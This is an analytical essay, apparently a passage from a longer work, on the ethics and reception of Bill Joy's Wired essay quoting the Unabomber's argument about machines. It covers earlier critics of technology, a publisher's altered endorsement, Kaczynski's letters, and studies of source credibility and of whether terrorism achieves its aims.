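| *Responses to Joy in Wired* | Many letter writers share his forebodings | Most letters favorable, to the poster's disappointment |
| Woudhuysen | Notes the long quotation and Joy's disgust at the murders | "A summons to ignorance" |

Eleven of the thirteen responses in the table mention Kaczynski. Clark and Finney criticize Joy for the connection, Finney because of Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies. None of the thirteen argues that Joy should not have printed the passage.

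The thirteen responses in the table are a tiny fraction of the ten thousand articles that Kurzweil later claimed, and there must have been some indignation outside this group. Platt had some objection to publication, and The Register was annoyed, though it is unclear with whom. A Stanford University bibliography lists Joy's essay along with an article from the online magazine Feed called "Sympathy for the Unabomber?", but the title doesn't show whether the article was an attack or a defense. The table also includes no responses from the survivors of the bombings or the families of the dead, who had the best claim to be offended.

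The evidence includes responses from Joy's fiercest opponents, who had the most to gain from a scandal. Postrel wanted to show that his proposal was totalitarian, and the Extropians wanted to stop it from spreading. They knew about the quotation but mostly argued about surveillance, poverty and growth. Kurzweil's word "firestorm" may be fair for the argument over whether scientists should give up research, but the evidence of reaction to the quotation is limited to scattered discomfort, a few jibes and one extravagant insult on a mailing list.

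## Was it wrong to quote a murderer's argument?

Joy was right to take the argument seriously, because readers can check its reasoning without trusting Kaczynski. Quoting it also did little to reward the bombings, since the manifesto was already easy to find by 2000. The quotation is harder to defend to the people Kaczynski had hurt, and Joy could have found most of the argument in the work of earlier, nonviolent writers. Withholding Kaczynski's name for three paragraphs was fair to readers, but it used his murders to surprise them.

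### Does a murderer deserve a hearing?

*The Media's Tribute to the Unabomber, Theodore Kacynski*, an angry letter from the 1990s, describes a girl who had found her father covered in blood and still woke up screaming. It then asks whether the man responsible has "a right to a platform". One can ask this and still admit that Kaczynski might be correct about machines. People who argue in public accept that others may ignore them, but Kaczynski mailed bombs until two newspapers gave in. An editor who then prints him beside honest writers treats bombing as another way to get published.

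But hearing an argument mainly benefits the listeners. Readers who refuse to look at the passage won't learn about the danger if it is real, or why the passage is wrong if it isn't, and their refusal does nothing to Kaczynski. Moen remarked in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that the manifesto was widely known, yet nobody had given its ideas careful philosophical criticism. He published his own in 2019, 24 years after the newspapers printed the text.

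Anyone who calls the passage false because a murderer wrote it commits the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Suppose a murderer says that a bridge is unsafe because one of its bolts has sheared. His honesty matters a great deal to listeners who cannot get to the bridge, because they have to rely on his word, but anyone who can inspect the bolt does not need to trust him.

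In 1995 the newspapers had only Kaczynski's word that he would stop killing. Gelernter pointed this out in the lines that Joy quotes in his first note: "for all they knew he was lying anyway". Kaczynski did mislead them by writing "we" throughout the manifesto. *'. . . tell them I've gone to America'*, in the Sydney Review of Books, explains that he used the plural to hide that he was acting alone.

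The passage about machines does not require that kind of trust. It starts from a supposition and makes claims about how people treat useful machines, which readers can compare with history and their own habits. Some of Joy's readers did this. In Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), a selection of letters about the essay, the producer Amy Larkin answered Kaczynski's sentence about handing over power to the machines with the example of the automobile, to which she said people had already given up their air, land and water. Kaczynski uses the same example elsewhere in the manifesto.

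An author's identity can still be useful to a reader. Nobody has time to check every argument, so people sensibly choose what to read by reputation or by what editors decide to print. Weinstein, the political theorist, was therefore right to be wary at first of a text published under threat of violence, since the newspapers' decision to print it was no evidence of its quality. The threat was a good reason not to start reading the manifesto, but it would not have justified rejecting the argument after reading it. Knowing that Kaczynski wanted a revolution also helps a reader find gaps in his argument, because someone with that aim has a motive to leave out elections and laws, which might make reform look possible.

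### Did the quotation reward the bombings?

Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that to get his message before the public and make a lasting impression, "we've had to kill people." Anyone who quotes him gives that message a little more of the attention he killed for, and may show other people with a cause that killing worked. Journalists worried about this in 1995. Rem Rieder, the editor of American Journalism Review, compared publishing the manifesto to "turning over a newspaper at gunpoint" (Poynter, 2015). John Honderich, the publisher of The Toronto Star, feared that copycats would demand publication too, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Unabomber's Manifesto*.

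Joy's defenders can answer that the manifesto was already widely available by 2000. David Kaczynski and his wife had read parts of it online at a college library before they went to the FBI. Weinstein got his copy from a colleague who had pulled it "out of cyberspace". Joy took the passage from a book already on sale. The newspapers had also already shown would-be bombers that violence could get a text printed.

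This is a good answer about access, but Kaczynski also wanted attention. A text that anyone can find may still have few readers, and Joy quoted part of it in a popular magazine, along with a respected scientist's opinion that it had some merit. Each writer who quotes the manifesto can also truthfully say that one more quotation makes no difference, yet together these writers keep it in circulation. Kaczynski's argument about machines has the same form, in which many harmless steps add up to something nobody chose.

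Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, asked in an article for The Atlantic, *Bloody-Minded Philosophers*, whether the decision to publish was "coming home to roost". He granted that it may have saved lives by leading to Kaczynski's arrest, but he thought it had set "a dangerous precedent" because "Terrorism gets attention." His example was James J. Lee, who tried to take hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland before a police sniper killed him.

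Tenner admits that the cases differ. Lee had protested openly before he turned violent, while Kaczynski bombed people for years before he published his reasons. The resemblance is also weak evidence that Lee learned from Kaczynski, since people were using violence to publicize causes long before 1995. Tenner's warning is about giving in to a threat, and nobody was threatening Joy.

Anders Behring Breivik is a harder case. On July 22, 2011, he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then shot 69 dead on the island of Utøya, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He had written a manifesto and copied parts of it from Kaczynski's. In *Lasting impact of the Unabomber's manifesto*, an internet forum member who had not read Breivik's manifesto said he had heard that it "lifts big chunks". The copied parts reportedly came from Kaczynski's attack on leftists, which suited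 Breivik's hatred of multiculturalism.

Breivik's copying shows that a text does not become harmless once everyone can get it. It is less clear that the manifesto made him more dangerous, because he may have borrowed its words for a plan he already had. His copying also has little bearing on whether Joy was wrong to quote the manifesto. The passage in Wired is about machines, and its only mention of leftists is a sneer at "soft-hearted liberals". Breivik could also find the whole manifesto online without Joy's help.

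The copycats that Honderich feared do not seem to have appeared. Poynter's article, written 20 years after the manifesto was published, mentions no later case of a killer forcing a newspaper to print one. A likely reason is that killers can now publish their own manifestos online.

### What Gelernter objected to

Gelernter had the best claim to say whether Joy had wronged the victims, but he does not seem to have commented publicly on the essay. Wired printed no letter from him. Only two of the letters it did print name Kaczynski, and neither objects to the quotation. Gelernter, Joy and Kurzweil all took part in a debate on future technology at Carnegie Mellon University. In the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Gelerntner, Joy face off*, Gelernter argues that computers hardly affect the things people care about most, such as families and religion, but does not mention the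 quotation.

Gelernter did have a lot to say about how other people treated Kaczynski. In C-SPAN's *Drawing Life* (1997), an interview about his memoir, he described coming home after about six weeks in the hospital to as many as a dozen calls an hour from reporters. They wanted him to speak as a victim, and he thought no man in his right mind would want to see himself that way. He also disliked how they talked about the bomber, and admired the FBI agents he met because they saw criminals "as evil and not as curiosities". When a news magazine called Kaczynski a "Mad Genius" on its cover, Gelernter replied that people like to call a criminal mad because it saves them from judging him.

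Gelernter believed that this reluctance to judge had spread from intellectuals to the whole country. The Mises Review's *The Left's Favorite Killer* (1998) found the theory intriguing but doubted its premise that Americans were indifferent to terrorism. The doubt is reasonable, since Kaczynski had just received a life sentence and hardly anyone was defending the murders.

Gelernter's most relevant comments are in *Unresolved Evil* (1998), an essay now in the Washington Examiner's archive. He had learned that a Harvard literature course listed "Unabomber" among its readings, along with Kant and Rousseau. He objected because Kaczynski had made the list "not despite his vicious crimes but because of them". Kaczynski had attacked people to win attention for his ideas, which was what he wanted most, and Harvard had given it to him. Gelernter did not object to reading bad men in general, and had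 praised the books of the novelist Norman Mailer, who had stabbed his wife.

To support this, Gelernter claimed that no serious person had ever called the manifesto new, well argued or well written. He overlooked the praise from Wilson and Weinstein. Some readers evidently valued the manifesto for its content, but Gelernter was right that they would never have seen it without the bombs.

Joy condemns the crimes, which was Gelernter's main demand. But his phrase "criminally insane" is close to the label that Gelernter thought let people avoid judging. Kaczynski was also in Wired partly because of his crimes, since Joy's surprise depends on the murders. Joy's friends would have felt nothing if they had turned the page and found that an obscure mathematician wrote the passage.

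Gelernter also had a special reason to find the argument hard to separate from the bombing. The passage begins by supposing that "the computer scientists succeed", and Kaczynski had tried to kill him, a computer scientist, partly to prevent that success. *Steeling beauty*, Cornwell's (1998) profile of Gelernter, quotes a letter Kaczynski sent him after the attack. In it, Kaczynski mocked him for opening the package and wrote that computer science would make no progress without computer scientists.

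Still, injured people do not get to decide which arguments others may discuss, and they can have mixed feelings themselves. When the government planned to auction Kaczynski's papers to compensate four of his victims, Gelernter told a federal court in 2005 that the sale could become a "P.R. bonanza" for Kaczynski. He later told the Yale Daily News that the idea was "revolting, sickening, profoundly despicable", but that he would love to see some of the victims get restitution. He was still unwilling to forgive Kaczynski, and once told his editor Joseph Bottum that doing so would be an immoral act, as Bottum recalls in *David Gelernter and the Life of the Mind*.

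A writer with a good reason to quote Kaczynski may therefore do so even if it hurts someone, but he should try to limit the hurt. Joy names his injured friend, Gelernter, and describes him as a brilliant scientist, which is more considerate than presenting him only as a victim. He does not name the three people who were killed, Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray, though he could have given each of them a sentence. *Memo to Mangione* (Saunders, 2025), a column addressed to an admirer of the manifesto who was awaiting trial for murder, recommends reading the victims' obituaries instead. Mosser's youngest child was 15 months old when he died, and Gelernter thought that erasing a father from a child's memory was the most evil crime he could imagine.

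### Who had made the argument before?

Gelernter's stronger point was that Kaczynski's ideas were not new. Joy had read a history of such ideas, George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, and quotes it later in the essay. Dyson took his title from a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

Butler developed the letter into part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). A scholar in the novel argues that machines evolve much as animals do and that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He thinks people would die out within six weeks if they lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more. This contains most of the drift argument: power passes to the machines gradually, without their seizing it, and people cannot safely go back. But it lacks the step in which people let machines make decisions because the machines decide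 better. Butler's people mainly feed and repair their machines. The book is also a satire, so Joy could not have presented the warning as Butler's considered opinion.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closest to making the whole argument in Kaczynski's passage. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that a machine that learns may make decisions its owners would never accept, and that people who hand it their responsibilities will suffer for it. He was more worried that a small group would use machines to control everyone else, the danger described in the second half of the passage. In 1960 he added that machines might act too fast for people to correct them. Unlike Butler and Kaczynski, he did not emphasize that people might be unable to survive without the machines.

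Wiener would also have suited Joy because he had practiced the kind of restraint that Joy was asking of scientists. In 1947 he publicly refused to help Boeing develop missiles, as David Isles, a mathematician at Tufts, reminded Wired's readers. Kaczynski had probably read Wiener, too. His assigned reading as a Harvard freshman included Wiener and the critic of technology Lewis Mumford, according to *The Unibomber in an Age of Limited Options* (2013). The Atlantic's *Harvard and the Making of the Unabomber* (2000) describes despair about technology as already common at Harvard when he arrived in 1958.

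Jacques Ellul influenced the manifesto more than Butler or Wiener did, but his ideas are further from this passage. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about "technique", his word for all the methods that people adopt because they are efficient. He argues that once one method is clearly the most efficient, people no longer have a real choice about using it. That helps explain why each step of the drift happens. But his "technique" includes administration and propaganda as well as machines, and his argument does not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people.

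Joy could also have turned to Gelernter. The American Prospect (2001) praises the debate between a lover and a hater of technology in Gelernter's *Mirror Worlds* (1991), the book that probably made him a target. The hater fears that detailed computer models of the world will lead people to "Know everything, feel nothing." Because this warning concerns experience rather than dependence, it could not have replaced the passage Joy quoted. But the debate shows that a computer scientist could fairly state the case against his own work without quoting a bomber.

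When people told Joy that his worries were not new, he asked whether the earlier warnings had reached anyone. The question was fair, since most of his colleagues were not reading Butler or Ellul. None of these earlier writers made both halves of the argument in three plain paragraphs about computers. Joy had also met the argument in Kaczynski's words, so leaving him out would have hidden its source. Joy therefore had good reasons to name Kaczynski, but he did not need to quote 600 words of his prose. He could have said in a few sentences where he found the argument and then quoted Wiener at length.

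### Is it fair to hide the name?

Many academic journals hide authors' names from the experts who review papers, so that a famous name does not sway the verdict. The reviewers know about this and agree to it, but Joy's friends and readers had not agreed to have the author's name withheld.

*Quote quiz answer*, a post on The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology and industry, shows another way to quote Kaczynski. The blogger had asked readers to identify a quotation about AI, which was the manifesto's drift argument with "machines" changed to "AI". In the answer, the blogger named Kaczynski, restored his wording and explained that the aim was to show that someone had expressed the idea in the 1990s, long before modern neural networks, and that a version of it was older than computers. The blogger thought people should judge ideas on their merits, and was not trying to discredit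 the argument by linking it to a terrorist.

The quiz was more open than Joy's essay because its readers knew that the blogger was hiding something, but it was less faithful to the text because the changed word made the passage sound more recent. Joy's delay in naming Kaczynski was a fair check on prejudice. He left the words alone and named the author as soon as the passage ended, so no attentive reader was misled for more than a minute or two. He also did not claim that people who had agreed with the passage now had to accept it. His readers lacked context, but the delay didn't cause that, since Joy did not supply the context after naming Kaczynski either.

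The check stops working once the name appears. The rest of the quiz answer, for example, endorses a rebuttal by Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, who points out that Kaczynski's cabin was full of things he had bought and that billions of people are leaving homes like it for cities. This is good evidence about whether people would want to live as Kaczynski did, but it doesn't answer the drift argument, which is about people who welcome machines. Kelly says they choose technology because it gives them more options, and Kaczynski's account is that dependence begins with such choices.

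If the aim was to show how old the idea is, the quiz could also have quoted Butler instead of Kaczynski. Readers would have dated the passage more than a century too late, and Butler's writing, unlike Kaczynski's, did not become famous through murder.

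## What use did Kaczynski and his admirers make of the essay?

Kaczynski's American publisher presented Joy's reluctant remark about three paragraphs as praise for a whole book. Kaczynski himself cited Joy as a respectable figure who had warned of the dangers of technology, but he thought relinquishment would fail because those who hold back lose out to those who don't. One admirer, a French army doctor, adapted Joy's title, and another, the philosopher David Skrbina, sent Kaczynski the essay. It is unclear whether the essay influenced the group that attacked nanotechnology researchers in Mexico from 2011.

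### The altered endorsement

Feral House, a press in Washington State, brought out Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010), which contains the manifesto along with later essays and letters. In a note at the front, the publisher denies any wish to justify the crimes but finds "a great deal of legitimate thought" in the book. The publisher adds that "technophiles like Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy" had also expressed their regard for Kaczynski's writing, and quotes Joy. The quotation differs from Joy's text in Wired in four places:

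| Joy in Wired | Joy as Feral House printed him |
| --- | --- |
| "Kaczynski's actions were murderous and, in my view, criminally insane." | Missing, with no mark of omission |
| "does not dismiss his argument; as difficult as it is" | An ellipsis replaces the semicolon, though nothing is missing there |
| "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" | "some merit in the reasoning in [Kaczynski's writing]" |
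| "I felt compelled to confront it" | Missing, with no mark of omission |

In Wired, the condemnation comes between Joy's fear that he could have been the next target and the words "He is clearly a Luddite". Without it, "He" refers to the Unabomber in the previous sentence, so readers have no reason to suspect a cut. The ellipsis comes one sentence too late and may have been a clumsy attempt to mark the cut, but the words in brackets can't be accidental.

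Feral House used brackets, which are meant to clarify a quotation, to change the meaning of Joy's remark. Joy was commenting on a passage of about 600 words, but the altered quotation applies his comment to a book of more than 400 pages. Nearly a hundred of those pages are letters to Skrbina that Kaczynski wrote years after Joy's essay came out.

The publisher names Kurzweil as an admirer but does not quote him. This is odd, because Kurzweil admitted that he agreed with much of the manifesto, which was a stronger endorsement than Joy's and could have been quoted without editing.

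Kaczynski was probably not responsible for the change. In an author's note of December 2009, he says he has no control over the book's promotion, expects to find some of it offensive, and dislikes the new title. Xenia, a Swiss publisher, released the first edition as *The Road to Revolution* in 2008. The publisher's disclaimer does not mention Joy.

After the Feral House edition of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, the altered words appeared again under "Praise" on a bookshop's page for a later edition. This version of the quotation starts at "He is clearly a Luddite", so it no longer skips the condemnation, but it keeps the bracketed phrase. Another blurb on the page recommends Kaczynski's work "despite his deeds", so whoever chose the blurbs did not exclude every mention of his crimes.

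### What Kaczynski thought of Joy

Skrbina, who taught at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus, asked Kaczynski in 2004 for his opinion of Joy's essay. Kaczynski's answer, dated August 29, appears in the fourth edition of *Technological Slavery* (2022). He had read the essay soon after it came out and already knew of most of the dangers in it. He thought it useful mainly because the fears of "a distinguished technophile" should help persuade other people. He assumed Joy's technical knowledge was solid but found his understanding of human nature and society naive. He reread the essay in case he had missed something, and his opinion did not change. He does not mention in this assessment that Joy had quoted him.

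Kaczynski later used Joy's name in this way. In the foreword to the book, he says that technological progress will end in disaster and adds, "This is not an eccentric opinion." As evidence he lists Joy, the British astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner. He points out that none of them is a radical, and that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and so would hardly fear it without good reason. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen similarly notes that prominent defenders of human enhancement had come to share some of Kaczynski's worries.

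People who speak against their own interests deserve extra attention, but Joy was not a fully independent witness, because Kaczynski's words had helped to alarm him. Joy also wrote hoping to prevent a disaster, so his essay supports the claim that technology is dangerous but not Kaczynski's claim that disaster is inevitable.

Kaczynski was in some ways less frightened than Joy. In April 2005 he told Skrbina that he thought a worldwide physical disaster within a few decades was less likely than some people believed. He remembered that the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others had made dire predictions in the 1960s, most of which had not come true. But he thought that Ehrlich, as a man of the left, had a motive to exaggerate and that Joy and Rees had none, so he wondered whether he was being naive. He also guessed that computers would match human intelligence significantly later than 2029, the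 date he attributed to Kurzweil, because experts in 1970 had expected it within 15 years.

### Why he thought relinquishment would fail

Kaczynski ridiculed Joy's call for an ethical code for scientists and his appeal to the Dalai Lama's teaching about love and compassion. He wrote that Joy was "out of touch with reality" if Joy thought "this kind of preaching" would accomplish anything. But in the sentence Kaczynski quotes, Joy says that verification will "also" require such a code. Joy had proposed inspections too, which Kaczynski's ridicule does not address.

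Kaczynski made a better case in his letters about reform in general, written partly to answer a colleague of Skrbina's. He described the problem of the commons, in which each person gains by not holding back, even though everyone would be better off if everyone held back. He knew people who considered the car a curse but drove anyway, because giving it up would make their lives much harder and change nothing. A laboratory that gave up dangerous research while its rivals carried on would be in the same position. But Kaczynski's other example was taxes, which people pay because the government compels them, and that example supports the enforcement Joy wanted.

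Enforcement is harder between countries. Kaczynski describes a kind of natural selection among societies, in which the most powerful ones spread and the rest copy them or collapse. Yet he admits an exception. Readiness for war had long helped European countries expand. By 2004, however, aggression had become a disadvantage, because any western European country that attacked another would have had to fight all the rest. He concludes that human will can affect which traits succeed.

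The same could be true of dangerous research if most countries punished anyone who pursued it. Kaczynski adds that western Europe still has to be ready for war with outsiders. By the same reasoning, relinquishment would work only if nearly every capable country joined.

He also argues that people act too late. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius predicted the greenhouse effect in 1896, and countries built nuclear power plants before anyone knew how to dispose of the waste safely. The benefits of a new technology are usually obvious at once, while the harms are often indirect. In March 2005 he listed more than a dozen problems, from nuclear weapons to the possible replacement of people by intelligent machines. He challenged Skrbina and his colleague to name one society that had solved so many problems this serious by piecemeal reform.

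One item on the list, ozone depletion, is a poor example. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that cause it, and by 2005 industrial countries had almost entirely stopped making the worst of them. Countries jointly gave up a profitable technology they were already using, although a ban on intelligent robots would be much harder to agree on, since manufacturers of the chemicals had substitutes and nobody had to give up refrigerators. One success does not meet Kaczynski's challenge, but Joy was not trying to solve every problem on the list.

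Having rejected reform, Kaczynski argues for revolution. He tells Skrbina that he shouldn't have to prove how serious the situation is, because Joy and others have already done so. Since the possible results include human extinction, he does not think anyone needs to be even 90 percent certain that revolution is necessary. Finney had warned in 2000 that Joy's premises could lead to this kind of reasoning. Kaczynski admits that the collapse he wants would be a disaster, but he expects it to avert a greater one later.

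The foreword to the 2008 and 2010 editions calls for a movement oriented toward practical action, "without renouncing a priori the most extreme forms of action". The 2022 edition omits those words from the same foreword without marking the omission.

### Kurzweil and the "techies"

Kaczynski had less respect for Kurzweil, whom he suspected of being "more of a showman than a serious thinker". In a July 2005 letter, he agreed with Kurzweil that technology was advancing at an accelerating and dangerous rate, but thought him "dead wrong" to believe that people could steer it. Kaczynski, who had already bombed scientists, then asked about those who do the research and those who pay for it: "Are they criminals? Should they be punished?" He did not answer these questions in the letter.

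He returned to Kurzweil in *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), a section of *Anti-Tech Revolution* that also circulates separately. By "techies" he means people such as Kurzweil and Kelly, who he says treat speculation about a technological utopia as near certainty. Kurzweil had predicted that people would escape the choice in the quoted passage by merging with machines. Kaczynski answers that merging would not save them for long. He argues that governments, companies and other competing groups look after people only while they need them, and that people cost far more to maintain than machines. Once machines can do everything, groups that go on supporting useless people will lose to groups that don't. He says the same competition would soon eliminate human-machine hybrids and minds copied into computers.

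This is bleaker than the passage Joy quoted, where a kindly elite might look after everyone else. By 2016 Kaczynski had come to expect that the elite would disappear too, once it was no longer useful. The new argument fixes a weakness in the old one, which treated the elite as a single group free to be kind or cruel. But Kaczynski now writes that natural selection "guarantees" that groups will act mainly for their own survival, although in 2004 he had allowed that human will could change what survival requires. He also complains that the techies have no evidence for their beliefs about the future of society, a complaint that applies equally to his own forecast.

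### Barriot, Skrbina and Zerzan

Patrick Barriot, a doctor and former French army colonel, wrote one of the two afterwords to *The Road to Revolution*. He called it "Why the Future Needs Ted Kaczynski", a play on Joy's title. He writes that Joy "demonstrated the relevance" of Kaczynski's arguments, which is much more than Joy claimed. He also describes Kaczynski's violence as self-defense and compares the killings by left-wing groups such as Germany's Red Army Faction favorably with the violence of governments. Xenia had stated at the front of the book that Kaczynski's crimes "cannot and will never be justified". Feral House left Barriot's afterword out of its edition.

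Skrbina wrote the other afterword, *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (2010), which Feral House used as the introduction. He begins with human evolution, comparing the two million years of human existence to the life of a 50-year-old man. By his calculation, farming and cities would fill only the last three months, and he thinks nobody could adapt so quickly. Many of the harms he lists are already here, such as car accidents, obesity, depression and the extinction of species. Joy's views fit this argument poorly, because he feared future technologies and believed that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life.

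In the 2008 version, Skrbina cites a survey of 69,000 North Americans that classified 51 percent as "technological pessimists", and takes this as a sign of a widespread feeling that something is wrong. But by his own account, the label includes people who are merely indifferent to technology.

Skrbina also defended Kaczynski against critics. His *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, a reply to a 2013 magazine article, opens with "a quick study in comparative morality". His example is an American helicopter attack that killed five people sitting outside in an Afghan village. The comparison may show that people condemn some killings more readily than others, but it does not make Kaczynski's killings any better.

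John Zerzan, an anarchist writer from Oregon who took Kaczynski's ideas seriously in the 1990s, objects to civilization itself, starting with the adoption of farming ten thousand years ago. Kaczynski did not share the view of the past held by Zerzan's school, and *Technological Slavery* includes a long critique of it. The book's bibliography lists both Zerzan and Joy. Zerzan could use Joy's fears to embarrass defenders of technology, but Joy's plan to keep modern society and give up its most dangerous research offers little to someone who rejects civilization.

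### The attacks in Mexico

Starting in 2011, a Mexican group called Individuals Tending Toward Savagery attacked people and institutions connected with nanotechnology. That August, it injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The group drew on Kaczynski at first but later distanced itself from him.

Its members shared Joy's fear of self-replicating nanotechnology, but they may not have got the idea from him. Drexler had described gray goo in 1986, and journalists and novelists had made it familiar by 2011. They could also have found Kaczynski without Wired, since he thanks a Spanish correspondent in his foreword to *The Road to Revolution* for translating many of his writings. That foreword also mentions Joy, so an indirect influence is possible but unproven. Any attackers who did read Joy ignored his remedy, which depended on the cooperation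 of scientists like the ones they injured.

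## Does a terrorist's support discredit an idea or spread it?

A terrorist's support can discredit an idea or help spread it. People find an argument less convincing when it comes from someone they distrust, but the difference often shrinks within weeks. Groups that attack civilians get attention but rarely the policies they demand, and they can turn the public against a whole cause. In some experiments, though, radicals make the moderates on their own side slightly more popular. None of this research tested an essay that quotes a killer to disown him, so it applies to Joy's only by analogy. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, put Kaczynski's face on a billboard to discredit belief in global warming, but Heartland itself suffered most of the visible damage.

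### The same article under two names

Kurzweil and Molly disagreed about whether people would reject a terrorist's ideas along with his crimes. Half a century earlier, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had tested a much milder version of that question in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They had students in a Yale history course read four short articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of movie theaters. Each article carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1 percent had. The name appeared at the end of each article, much as Kaczynski's appears after the passage in Wired.

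The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Some data came from 223 students, but the main results come from the 61 who attended all three sessions. The table shows how often they moved toward an article's conclusion, minus how often they moved away from it.

| | Trusted name | Distrusted name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
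| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| Four weeks after reading | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Articles under distrusted names lost most of their immediate effect, but four weeks later they were as persuasive as the others. The students had learned the facts equally well under either kind of name, so distrust had affected whether they accepted the articles but not how well they remembered them. Most could still name the distrusted author if asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that a message can regain its effect without people forgetting its source, as long as they stop thinking of the source when they think of the message. Psychologists call this delayed gain the *sleeper effect*.

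The experiment was small, and every student read the articles, so it can't show whether the distrusted names reduced persuasion or the trusted ones increased it. Later researchers combined many such studies, usually reporting the results as *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis that put the immediate advantage of a credible source at 0.35 to 0.42. That is large enough to matter, but far from the automatic rejection Molly feared.

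The sleeper effect is weaker than the Yale results suggest. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, analyzed 72 data sets from 24 reports. People who had received a message from a discredited source agreed with it slightly more as time passed (*d* = 0.08), but so did people who had received no message. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell (*d* = −0.21), and on average this decline explained most of the narrowing between credible and discredited sources.

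A real increase of about 0.25 appeared when people learned of the bad source after the message and had the ability and motivation to think about what they had read. Joy's essay roughly meets these conditions, because he named Kaczynski only after the passage and many readers of Wired knew and cared about computers. The passage is also similar in length to the messages in these studies, at about 600 words compared with an average of 510. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a 2026 study, offers an explanation of why the timing could matter. Someone who knows about a bad source from the start builds the distrust into their understanding of the story, whereas someone who finds out later stores it as a separate memory, which can become disconnected from the story.

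These results suggest that Kaczynski's name would have made the passage less convincing at first, and that some readers would later have remembered the argument without thinking of him. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and his position are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind. They had deliberately chosen sources who could plausibly have taken either side. Nobody would expect Kaczynski to write in favor of intelligent machines, and he may be the first person many Americans think of when they hear of someone opposing technology.

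Reminders can also undo the effect. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín include, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of the discredited source just before measuring their opinions again. Agreement fell among those people (*d* = −0.21) and rose among the rest (*d* = 0.11), although both changes could have been due to chance. A critic who mentions the Unabomber whenever Joy's essay comes up supplies the same kind of reminder.

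The experiments also measured opinion of the discredited source's own message, which here would be the Unabomber's passage about machines. Joy argued for relinquishment in his own words and under his own name, and in 2000 his credibility was closer to Oppenheimer's than to Pravda's. The experiments did not test whether distrust of a quoted author spreads to the person quoting him, and none of them used a source as repellent as a serial killer.

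### What people infer from a bombing

Research on terrorism covers sufficiently repellent sources, but it studies governments and whole populations instead of readers. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) compared the stated aims of the 28 groups that the State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 with what they had achieved. The groups had achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7 percent. By comparison, a leading study of economic sanctions, which few experts consider very effective, had found a success rate of 34 percent.

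Hezbollah had two of the three successes, driving first foreign peacekeepers and then Israel out of southern Lebanon. The third was a partial success by the Tamil Tigers, who took control of part of Sri Lanka. Both groups attacked mostly military targets. By Abrahms's scoring, the groups that attacked mostly civilians achieved none of their demands.

His explanation comes from the social psychologist Edward Jones, who found that people infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions. If a boy's mother closes the door and the room becomes quieter, the boy concludes that she wanted quiet. When bombs kill civilians and spread fear, the public similarly concludes that the bombers want to destroy its society, whatever they demand. The public then sees no point in concessions, because none would satisfy someone with that goal.

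Abrahms's first case is Russian opinion about Chechnya. During the war of 1994 to 1996, when Chechen fighters mainly attacked soldiers, about 70 percent of Russians opposed the war, and most favored a territorial compromise. In September 1999, bombs at three apartment buildings in Moscow and Volgodonsk killed 229 civilians, and the government blamed Chechens. Afterwards, only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, and six months later 73 percent wanted federal troops to advance.

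The poll results are relevant to Joy because the bombings harmed a cause that had far more supporters than people who could have planted the bombs. Yet Russians distrusted the Chechens more than the proposal itself. 71 percent still liked the idea of trading land for peace, but Russians had stopped trusting the Chechens to keep the bargain, and most often gave the terrorist acts as their reason. Abrahms cannot rule out other causes, since several years had passed between the wars and foreign jihadists had begun using Chechnya as a base.

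Other scholars think terrorism works better than this. The political scientist Robert Pape counted significant policy changes after six of eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Abrahms answers that ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counted minor gains, such as the release of one prisoner, as victories. A critic named Hillyard stressed that terrorists provoke governments into overreacting. Abrahms replies in Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010) that overreaction is the opposite of compliance, and that if both count as success, terrorism can never fail.

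His own count has weaknesses too. A group that won and disbanded before 2001 would not be on the State Department's list, which lowers the success rate. He also counts four "limited" successes as neither successes nor failures. Three of them belong to groups that mainly attacked civilians, so the finding that such groups never succeed depends partly on that classification. And groups may attack civilians because they are too weak to fight soldiers, in which case weakness could explain both the tactic and the failure.

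Kaczynski failed completely by Abrahms's measure, since no government dismantled its industry. Abrahms does not count attention as success, but he accepts that terrorism often wins it, as Kaczynski did when his manifesto was published.

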